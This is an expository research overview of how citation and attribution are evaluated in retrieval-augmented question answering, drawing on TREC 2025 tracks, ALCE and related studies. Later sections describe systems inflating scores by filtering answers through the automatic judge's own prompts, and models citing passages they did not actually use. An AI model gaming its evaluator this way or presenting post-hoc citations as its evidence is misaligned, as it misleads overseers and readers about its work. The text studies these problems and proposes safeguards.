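A citation can be accurate but nearly useless if it points to a long text. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme case, using whole novels as sources. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote about 1,000 questions on each of two books, with answers meant to depend on many parts of the text. It then acted as an AutoAIS judge, with the full book in its input. *Les Misérables* has 732,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and *The Wild Huntress*, a little-known novel by Mayne Reid, has 230,000. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge accepted.

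| What the answering model received | *Les Misérables* | *The Wild Huntress* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 87.7 | 27.3 |
| 4,000 tokens found by BM25 (Claude 3) | 85.6 | 72.2 |
| 4,000 tokens found by BM25 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 84.6 | 72.1 |
| The whole book (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 92.2 | 90.0 |

On the obscure novel, answers based on the whole book scored 18 points higher than answers based on retrieved extracts. A gap would be expected if much of the evidence lay outside the 4,000 tokens that a keyword search selected. On the famous novel, a model given no text did about as well as the models given extracts.

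That result shows that when the source is a whole book, the score doesn't measure whether a system can locate its evidence. An answer from memory passes if the book supports it somewhere, and a reader who wanted to check it would have to search the novel. The same model also wrote the questions, judged the answers and produced some of them. It was prompted to judge whether each answer was factually correct given the book, and a judge that already knows *Les Misérables* could do that without finding the passage.

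At the other extreme, a system can point to individual sentences. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) gave models a question, an answer and a text, and had them pick out the sentences that supported the answer. In SQuAD, where each question is about a single passage, one short stretch of text is normally enough. HotpotQA's questions require sentences from different places, often different articles.

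| Model | SQuAD precision (%) | SQuAD recall (%) | HotpotQA precision (%) | HotpotQA recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 95.3 | 95.6 | 87.6 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-NeMo, 12 billion | 89.5 | 94.5 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 37.5 | 62.0 | 5.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 1 billion, trained for the task | 96.0 | 96.2 | 89.6 | 69.4 |

The 70-billion-parameter model found almost every supporting sentence on SQuAD but little more than a third of them on HotpotQA, where the sentences it chose were usually correct. It would get about the same score on HotpotQA by choosing one correct sentence when the answer needed two or three. Buchmann and Gurevych found the same pattern in models that cited the document containing the answer but not the one that led to it.

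Training helped a great deal. Radevski and colleagues built training data by choosing sentences first, following links between Wikipedia articles, and then having a language model write a question and answer that depended on them, so the correct citations were known in advance. They also added related articles as distractors. After training on this data, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one 70 times its size on HotpotQA, though the training examples resemble HotpotQA's questions quite closely. On rewritten conversational questions from more varied sources, the larger model scored higher, with an F1 of 79.8% against 74.8%. In a user study, people checked answers faster and more accurately when they saw the supporting sentences.

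Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters have more trouble when they must write the answer and quote the evidence at the same time. Yeginbergen and colleagues asked two such models to follow every claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation, a format called FullCite. The simplest version uses only instructions. Another version compares each quotation with the named document afterwards and replaces it with the closest matching text. Each cell gives the F1 for naming the right document, followed by the F1 for quoting the right words.

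| Model and method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, quotations corrected | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instructions only | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, quotations corrected | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |

In every case, the models named the right document more often than they quoted the right words, and Qwen did so ten times as often on ExpertQA. Correcting the quotations usually narrowed the gap, so the models had often found roughly the right place and miscopied it. On ASQA, Qwen's document score rose from 33.9 to 81.0, which the correction can't fully explain because it doesn't change which document is cited. The runs that relied on instructions probably also lost marks for citations that were missing or in the wrong format.

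The models also favoured the documents that came first. On BioASQ, where each question comes with about five documents, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two. If the models had cited all the documents equally often, the figure would have been about 40%.

The quotation scores depend on which words the answer key treats as correct. For ASQA and ExpertQA, another language model marked those words, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They discarded about 850 questions whose documents gave only general background. The remaining questions all have explicit evidence, so the task may be harder with real documents, where support is often implicit. But a quotation that supports the claim scores as a mistake if it comes from a different sentence than the marked one.

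### Incomplete lists of evidence

Any list of correct passages may omit others that also support the answer, so a good citation can be marked wrong. Natural Questions lists one paragraph per answer, and the additional search for KILT raised the average only to 1.57. Suppose five paragraphs in Wikipedia support an answer, and a system is equally likely to cite any of them. With one paragraph listed, 20% of its citations would count as correct, and with 1.57 listed, 31% would, although all of them are good. The list also favors systems whose search resembles the one the annotators used, because such systems tend to cite the paragraphs the annotators found.

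Other collections vary in how completely they label evidence. *RIVO* (2026) extended the BrowseComp-Plus corpus to 130,401 documents and added newly verified evidence. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions on long documents, reports that its labels missed necessary evidence in only 2.67% of the cases that people inspected, possibly because annotators can read all of one document. Labels can also include bad evidence. In *UniCoRn* (2026), which tests ways of shortening retrieved text, people reviewed 1,057 marked passages and found 64.7% fully relevant, 24.6% partly relevant and 10.7% irrelevant.

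Incomplete lists of relevant documents can do most harm when evaluators use them to decide whether a system should have declined to answer. A common shortcut treats a question as unanswerable if none of the retrieved documents is on the list. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tests this shortcut on 858 questions from conversations about subjects such as law and biology. One user asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. The system retrieved a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only to glucose. The listed document contains the same passage word for word, but the retrieved copy has a different identifier, so the shortcut counts a correct answer as wrong and declining to answer as right.

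The researchers ran four search methods and had a language model read what each one retrieved. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. A "miss" is a question for which no listed document ranked in the top five.

| Search method | Ranking score | Misses (%) | Misses that contained the answer anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
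| BM25, latest question only | 0.18 | 72 | 28 |
| BM25, with the conversation so far | 0.44 | 35 | 45 |
| BM25 with rewritten queries | 0.55 | 23 | 68 |
| The same, plus a vector search | 0.59 | 18 | 72 |

The shortcut gets less accurate as the search improves. A better search leaves fewer misses, so the total number of mislabelled questions fell from 173 to about 114. But refusals are scored only on the misses, and with the best method most of those are mislabelled. A system that declined on every miss would therefore mostly be refusing questions it could have answered.

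To test whether the language model had been too generous, Kochergin and Konovalov checked whether a small model could answer from the disputed documents. It was right on 62% to 67% of the misses that supposedly contained the answer, on 23% to 30% of the genuine misses, and on 1% when it had no documents. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 250 cases blind and found the same decline, though it accepted somewhat fewer of the disputed documents. On MTRAG, whose labels come from human annotators, the shortcut's accuracy also fell, but less, from 72% to 50%. Many of the errors in the first set arose because its builders had added tempting "wrong" documents for each question without noticing that some contained the answer. BrowseComp-Plus gathered its distractors in a similar way, and *From Crawled to Published* left them out of its tests because they couldn't be verified as useless.

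The result also weakens the Strict RAG rule from the previous section, which rewards a system for declining to answer when the document with the answer is missing. The rule works only if evaluators know every document that contains the answer.

### One judged citation per sentence

Attributed question answering avoids these lists when a judge reads every new answer-passage pair. TREC evaluates support this way, but its judges read only the first citation.

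As the George Harrison example showed, the rule can penalise sentences that combine sources. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* gives examples from the request about sport and society, all judged against a web page that outlines the history of sport. One sentence mentions Jackie Robinson, the first Black player in modern major-league baseball, and adds that racial inequality is still a serious concern. It gets partial support, and would have got the same grade even if the system had cited a second source for present-day inequality. Another sentence only lists themes such as athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and gets full support. A system that combines two facts from two sources in one sentence can therefore score worse than one that makes a vague statement any general page would cover.

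A system could avoid the problem by splitting the sentence in two, since each half would then have its own first citation. This gives participants a reason to write short sentences, each supported by a single passage. Readers may find these sentences easier to check, but some statements, such as comparisons, lose their point when split.

### What a recall of 0.23 means

The 2025 track also scored search separately. Groups returned their 100 best passages for each request, and NIST's assessors judged passages for 22 requests. The highest recall at 100 was 0.235, and the run that ranked best by nDCG had a recall of 0.233. Taken at face value, these scores mean that even the best systems missed more than three quarters of the relevant passages.

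Much of that shortfall comes from how recall is calculated. Recall at 100 is the number of relevant passages in the top 100 divided by the total number of known relevant passages. If a request has 400 known relevant passages, a perfect list of 100 has a recall of 0.25. Soboroff and Awad (2026) explain in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that a topic with more relevant documents than the cut-off can't reach a recall of 1, however good the ranking.

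The 2025 requests were broad, so each probably had hundreds of relevant passages. The other scores give a rough idea of the number. At most 100 relevant passages fit in the top 100, so a recall of 0.235 implies at most about 425 known ones. If there were only 100, the run would have found 23 or 24, and with yes/no relevance its nDCG at 100 could not have exceeded about 0.38, even with all of them ranked first. It scored 0.595, which by the same reasoning suggests at least 200 relevant passages for a typical request. The highest possible recall would then be between 0.24 and 0.5, which makes 0.235 look respectable. The estimate is loose because TREC graded relevance on a five-point scale and requests differ.

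An answer also doesn't need all the relevant passages, since it could have at most 400 words and many of the passages repeat each other. The organisers cut each page into passages with a sliding window, so neighbouring passages can each count as relevant. A system could miss three quarters of the relevant passages and still have several sources for every point it made.

Recall treats all relevant passages alike, so it doesn't show whether a list misses the only source for one point. A list with 90 passages on athletes' pay and none on equipment can have the same recall as a more balanced list. Recall also ignores order. Two of the organisers' own runs had the same recall of 0.227, apparently because one had reordered the other's 100 passages, but the reordered run's nDCG over the first 30 results was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the other. A reader model that sees only the first 20 or 30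 passages would benefit from the better order.

Recall's denominator is uncertain too, because nobody can judge all 113.5 million passages. NIST pools the top results from selected runs, has assessors judge only that pool, and counts every other passage as not relevant. Soboroff and Awad report that this barely affected comparisons in TREC's early, smaller collections, where removing the relevant documents that only one run had found changed that run's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. They warn that the method can become biased when the pool is small compared with the collection. In 2025, assessors had time for only three submissions from each group, so they probably missed some relevant passages, and true recall is probably lower than 0.235.

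Recall is more useful for comparing systems than for grading them in absolute terms. The organisers' BM25 baseline had a recall of 0.11, less than half that of the best run on the same requests and judgements. Gaps in the pool don't affect the support scores, because assessors score support by reading the cited passage itself.

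## Ways a high score can mislead

A system can score very well on citations and still be a bad source of answers. Its sources may be wrong, or its answers may contain almost nothing useful. The model may also have ignored the passages it cites, or the developers may have built the judge into the system. A more accurate judge would help only with the last problem, because the judge checks only whether the cited passages support the answer.

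### False answers with good sources

Under AIS, a false answer passes if its source contains the same mistake. Disagreement between sources causes a similar problem, because the judge reads only the passage the system cites. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, includes a sample answer on whether enlarged tonsils are linked to malocclusion, a misalignment of the teeth. Two of the papers cited in the answer support the claim that children with enlarged tonsils are more likely to have certain types of malocclusion. Another concluded that tonsil size isn't a risk factor. A system would get full marks whether it answered "yes" and cited the first two papers or answered "no" and cited the other one.

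Rashkin and colleagues did not propose AIS as a measure of truth. Bohnet and colleagues expect users to judge the source for themselves, though they leave open how to detect errors and biases in web pages. But a user who reads only the paper the system cited won't learn that another paper contradicts it.

The BioGen track therefore asks systems to look for contrary evidence. Participants received 194 sentences from answers to medical questions, along with abstracts that support them. For each sentence, they had to search 26.8 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for up to three more supporting abstracts and up to three contradicting ones. If a system found both kinds, it had to list the contradicting ones first.

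The systems were much worse at finding contradicting abstracts than supporting ones. When a language model labelled the abstracts, the best F1 was 67.7% for supporting abstracts and 15.7% for contradicting ones. Experts also judged 244 abstracts for ten of the 40 questions. By their labels, the organisers' simple baseline had the best precision for contradicting abstracts, at 8.3%.

The scores may be low partly because there were few contradicting abstracts to find. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many of the 194 sentences have a contradicting abstract. One sentence describes cannabidiol as a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis, which few papers are likely to dispute.

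In another task, systems wrote complete answers to 30 questions from the public, and experts rated each sentence and citation. These are five of the 17 submissions that the experts rated in full.

| Submission | Acceptable answers (%) | Citations that support (%) | Citations that contradict (%) | Harmful sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 85.5 | 4.4 | 0 |
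| hltcoe-multiagt, Llama 70B (lpq) | 100 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | 86.7 | 45.0 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| uniud, run 3 | 93.3 | 22.6 | 3.2 | 0 |

The submission with the highest share of supporting citations had one of the higher rates of harmful sentences, while the one with the lowest share had none. Answers could have at most 250 words, so a 3% rate is probably about ten sentences at most, and the differences in harm may be due to chance. Still, the table shows why a medical evaluation needs the extra columns. A support score alone would rank uniud's submission last by a wide margin, although experts accepted 28 of its 30 answers. It would also treat a citation that contradicts a sentence the same as one that is off topic.

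### Good citations, little content

The easiest way to get perfect citations is to copy a passage and cite it. Gao and colleagues tried this with two fake systems on ASQA, the ambiguous questions in their ALCE benchmark. One returned the top search result as its answer, and the other returned only the first two sentences of that result.

| System | Citation recall | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
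| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 73.6 | 66.6 | 40.4 |
| Top passage, whole | 99.4 | 20.8 | 35.1 |
| Top passage, first two sentences | 98.7 | 67.2 | 18.9 |

The copying shows up in the other two scores, fluency and correctness. The fluency score is MAUVE, which compares the distribution of a system's texts with that of human answers. The correctness score is the share of the answer key's short answers that appear in the text.

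But each trick fails on only one of the two measures, fluency or correctness. The whole passage contains almost as many of the right answers as ChatGPT's text does, and its fluency score is low mainly because it is about 100 words long, while human answers average 65. The two-sentence version scores as well as ChatGPT on fluency but fails on correctness. Trimming the passage to 65 words might produce a passable score on both.

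The choice of correctness measure matters too. Earlier researchers had scored answers to ELI5, the Reddit questions, with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Copying the top search result scored 19.1 by ROUGE-L, and ChatGPT scored 20.6. Gao and colleagues instead had a language model extract three claims from each reference answer, and used an entailment model to check how many a system's answer contained. By that measure, copying scored 3.0 and ChatGPT scored 12.0.

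Participants in the TREC 2025 RAGTIME track wrote reports from news articles in up to four languages. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, a submission from Democritus University of Thrace had the highest automatic support score for short reports, with 97.1% of its sentences supported. But the automatic judge found less than 1% of the required content in its reports, and the human assessors found none.

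### Counting key facts

Evaluators now usually measure content by counting nuggets, the key facts that a good answer to a question should contain. For the 2025 RAG track, four language models extracted candidate nuggets from relevant passages. One of them merged the lists, and the software marked each nugget as "vital" or "okay". For some questions, NIST's assessors then rewrote or split nuggets and changed their importance labels. Finally, an assessor or a language model checked whether each answer contained each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

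The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* gives five of the nuggets for the request about sport and society, with the verdicts for one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | Theme | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | vital | pay | fully |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | vital | culture | partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | vital | business | partly |
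| Sport builds community identity | okay | society | fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | okay | business | not at all |

The track's main measure of content is "strict vital recall", the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full. This answer scores 1/3, since partial matches and "okay" nuggets don't count. The organisers also count a theme as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. This answer covers pay and society but not culture or business, so it scores 2/4.

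An answer made of vague, well-cited sentences would do badly on both measures, but neither one checks citations. A system could therefore get full marks for content that it invented or remembered, so these scores have to appear alongside citation scores. The RAGTIME track combines the two by counting a nugget only if the sentence containing it also has a supporting citation. BioGen's strictest completeness measure does the same. The uniud submission in the table above covered 33.3% of the points that experts considered necessary, but only 14.0% when the sentences also needed evidence.

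Measuring both nugget coverage and sentence support shows how much systems trade one for the other. In RAGTIME's short reports, the submission that human assessors scored highest for nugget coverage included 23.2% of the nuggets, and 31.2% of its sentences had full support. The submission with the best-supported sentences, at 64.3%, covered 17.8% of the nuggets. A ranking by support alone would hide that every system left out more than three quarters of what the assessors wanted.

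Scoring by nuggets brings back the answer key that Bohnet and colleagues had tried to do without. Someone has to decide in advance what a good answer contains, and an answer gets no credit for a true, well-cited fact that isn't on the list. Still, this key is better than an exact-match key. It lists facts instead of exact wordings, so "Julie Kavner" would match "Julie Deborah Kavner". It also needs to cover only what is important, while an exact-match key has to include every acceptable answer.

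### Citing a passage without using it

A language model can answer a question from its parameters and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited passage is among those the system retrieved.
2. The passage supports the statement.
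3. The passage causally affected the statement.

Support judges check only whether the cited passage supports the answer, not whether the model took the answer from that passage. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that names Berlin as the capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or already had the answer and looked for a passage that matched. Systems that add citations afterwards never take the answer from the cited passage, since they search for a source only after they have the answer.

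The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a phrase for which the model had cited a passage, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it into a different passage. The altered passage contained the phrase but no information that would justify citing it. They ran the model again and counted how often it cited the altered passage for the same phrase.

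| Where the researchers pasted the phrase | Questions | Model cited the altered passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12 |
| A passage the model had marked relevant but not cited | 702 | 57 |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55 |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase. In the first row, for example, the model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases.

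This is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words, at least among passages on the right topic, but weaker evidence about how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The paper's abstract puts the share at up to 57%, but that is how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had doctored, and normal passages don't contain stray phrases. The doctored passages also don't support the statements, so a support judge would reject most of these citations anyway. A support judge can't detect the problem when word matching leads to a passage that does support the statement, and the experiment doesn't count those cases.

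Command R+'s standard prompt may also encourage the behaviour. It has the model predict which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then write an answer without citations, and then write one with them. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model. They also had to assume that an added phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. They could verify this only by examining the model's internal states.

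### Testing use by changing the passages

Because the definition is causal, the natural test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* proposes two such tests. One adds irrelevant passages, which shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same. The experiment with pasted phrases is a version of this test. The other alters the relevant information in the cited passage, which should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it.

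For the question about Germany, an evaluator could replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" in the cited passage. If the model now answers "Bonn", it used the passage. If it still answers "Berlin", it may never have used the passage, or it may have used the original and then relied on its memory because the edited version looked wrong. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

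Removing the passage has a similar weakness. A simple measure of a passage's influence on a statement *s* is

influence = log *p*(*s* | all passages) − log *p*(*s* | all passages except the cited one)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the statement. Suppose two passages name Berlin as the capital. With both of them, the probability is 0.99. Without either one it is 0.98, and without both it is 0.60. Removing one passage at a time gives an influence of about 0.01 for each, so both look unused, although together they raise the probability considerably. ALCE's precision rule has the same difficulty with overlapping citations. Evaluators can remove passages in groups, but the number of possible groups doubles with every extra passage.

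*Rethinking Agentic RAG* deleted the supporting passages from the corpus, and its standard agent still answered about a tenth of the questions correctly. Those answers can't have depended on the deleted text. If the passages were restored, the agent might well cite them when answering the same questions, and a support judge would then accept citations to evidence that the agent didn't need.

### Whether use matters

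Attributed question answering is deliberately defined without regard to how a system produces its answer and pointer. However the system produced them, the reader gets the same evidence and can check it just as quickly. People often know a fact before they look up a reference for it, and few readers would object to the reference because of that. It is also much easier to measure whether a source supports an answer than whether the system used the source. A judge of support needs only the two texts, while a test of use needs repeated runs of the system, and nobody knows the right result in advance.

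The argument against this is strongest where readers can't easily check the source. A study of Command R+ gives law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a quick comparison may miss a subtle mismatch. Readers in these fields may take a citation as a sign that the model worked from the document, and trust the answer more than the evidence warrants.

Whether a model uses the passage it cites also matters when the corpus changes. Suppose a hospital replaces a guideline with one that halves the recommended dose of a drug. A model that takes the dose from the passage will give the new one, while a model that answers from memory will give the old one, even though both had perfect citations before the change. A support judge would catch the error, because the new guideline doesn't support the old dose, but only if someone repeats the evaluation. Support is therefore enough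 for scoring a particular set of answers, but it is a poor guide to how the system will behave when the documents and the model's memory disagree.

### Choosing citations with the judge

Bohnet and colleagues tested versions of their systems in which AutoAIS, the automatic judge, chose which of the 50 retrieved paragraphs to cite. AutoAIS would have been scoring its own choices, so they had only people rate these versions. The human scores still rose, from 65.5% to 71.4% for retrieve-then-read and from 55.6% to 59.0% for post-hoc retrieval. If the samples were independent, the first gain is almost three standard errors and very likely real, while the second is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance.

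People nevertheless rated these versions lower than their AutoAIS scores would predict. For the other systems, human and AutoAIS scores lie close to a straight line, and both new versions fall below it. This happens because picking the paragraph with the highest score favors paragraphs that the judge has mistakenly scored too high. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one in every 100 paragraphs that don't support an answer. If none of the 50 paragraphs supports the answer and the errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The system will then cite a paragraph that doesn't support its answer, and an evaluation with the same judge will count this as a success.

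ALCE's best-of-four answers showed the same effect, gaining more on the automatic score than in human ratings. This effect is why Bohnet and colleagues advise against using AutoAIS to score a system that contains AutoAIS.

### Systems that anticipate the judge

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how far a system could inflate its scores in this way. They built Crucible, which writes its own list of nuggets from the retrieved documents, extracts sentences that cover them, and assembles the sentences into a report with citations. They tested it with Auto-ARGUE, an automatic version of the ARGUE framework, on 19 report requests from TREC 2024 for which assessors had written the official nuggets without help from a language model. Crucible and the judge both used Llama-3.3-70B.

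In one experiment, Crucible ran each candidate sentence through the judge's own prompts and discarded the sentences that failed. Filtering by the citation check raised the automatic citation score by 18% to 20%. Filtering by the nugget check raised the number of nuggets per sentence by up to 140%, but the reports usually covered fewer nuggets overall because the filter only removes sentences.

In another experiment, Crucible received the official nuggets instead of its own list and covered 44% to 59% more of them. With the filters added, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four of the judge's measures. Dietz and colleagues don't regard this as real progress. Members of the team compared an ordinary report with one from the fully informed version, both about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in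 the informed version more trustworthy. This is weak evidence, since the system's own developers compared only two reports, but it doesn't suggest a near-perfect system.

A developer can gain these advantages without cheating. Organisers often publish their prompts, and a system may run on the same model as the judge. Even without the official nuggets, Crucible sometimes generated one of them, such as the question of how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Such matches are more likely when language models also propose the official nuggets, as they did for the 2025 RAG track.

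### What people thought of the filtered citations

Dietz and colleagues entered Crucible in several TREC tracks in 2025. They report that in RAGTIME, filtering raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and that their filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where NIST's assessors graded the citations, their variants' weighted precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The automatic judge gave nearly equal scores to variants of a kind that human assessors scored very differently. But the two tracks used different questions, documents and scoring rules, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how much the filter inflated the score.

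The RAGTIME results allow a closer comparison because they include both automatic and human scores for the same short reports. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describes the submission cru-ansR- as a filtered version of Crucible. The submission cru-ansR-bareconf- is probably unfiltered, since its automatic score matches the 0.83 that Dietz and colleagues give.

| Submission | Automatic support | Human support |
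|---|---|---|
| cru-ansR-bareconf- (probably unfiltered) | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| cru-ansR-conf- | 0.946 | 0.541 |
| cru-ansR- | 0.940 | 0.549 |
| cru-ablR- | 0.961 | 0.559 |
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- | 0.934 | 0.643 |
| Organisers' extractive baseline | 0.771 | 0.550 |

Crucible's highest official automatic score is 0.961, slightly below the 0.99 in *Insider Knowledge*. The closest pair in the table is probably cru-ansR-bareconf- and cru-ansR-conf-. Between them, the automatic score rises by 12 points and the human score by 5, so people confirmed less than half of the gain.

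The organisers' baseline shows how the filter can distort a ranking. The automatic judge scored it at least 14 points below each of Crucible's eight highest-scoring submissions, but human scores placed it above four of them and below the other four.

The human column also has flaws. Because of an error in distributing the work, assessors judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 sentence-document pairs, and GPT-5 Mini labelled the rest. Under the human standard, a sentence counted only if each of its citations fully supported it. This strictness lowered everyone's scores. Several groups other than Crucible's had gaps of 40 points between the two columns, so the size of the gap is not a sign of tuning to the judge.

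Crucible also did well when humans judged support. Its submissions took the top four places in RAGTIME, and another was among the best in the RAG track. Dietz and colleagues recommend that future systems filter their citations in this way. A developer can reasonably keep the filter because it removes bad citations, and use a different judge to measure how many it removed.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to judge answers with a different model from the one the system uses. Dietz and colleagues suggest withholding the judging model from developers, or combining several prompts so that copying any one of them helps little. These measures aren't foolproof. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the TREC assessors, so a system that filters with one model may also exploit some of the other's mistakes. So people should still judge a sample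 of each important system's answers.

Organisers can also keep the nuggets secret. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that support blind evaluation, such as TIRA, where organisers can test systems without showing developers the test data. This makes it harder for outsiders to inspect or reuse an evaluation. Bohnet and colleagues published every output and rating, which let other researchers build better judges, but developers could also use that data to tune a system to those judges.

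Finally, researchers can test judges on systems that try to exploit them. The usual check compares a judge's ranking with a human one, but only for systems that already exist. In an experiment that Dietz and colleagues summarise, Clarke and Dietz took submissions to the 2024 RAG track and reordered their search results using relevance labels from UMBRELA, an automatic judge. Human assessors found that the results improved, but UMBRELA's ranking of systems agreed much less with the human one. Kendall's tau for the top 60 systems was 0.63, compared with 0.89 in an earlier study of ordinary systems, and for the top ten it was 0.38.

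With a tau of 0.38, the two rankings put about 69% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Developers most need a reliable judge when they compare the best systems, and those systems are the most likely to include their own judge. Before adopting a judge, evaluators can measure this loss of agreement by running existing systems through a filter like Crucible's. The TREC Auto-Judge track has begun to do so, and includes the team's test systems in its blind evaluation.
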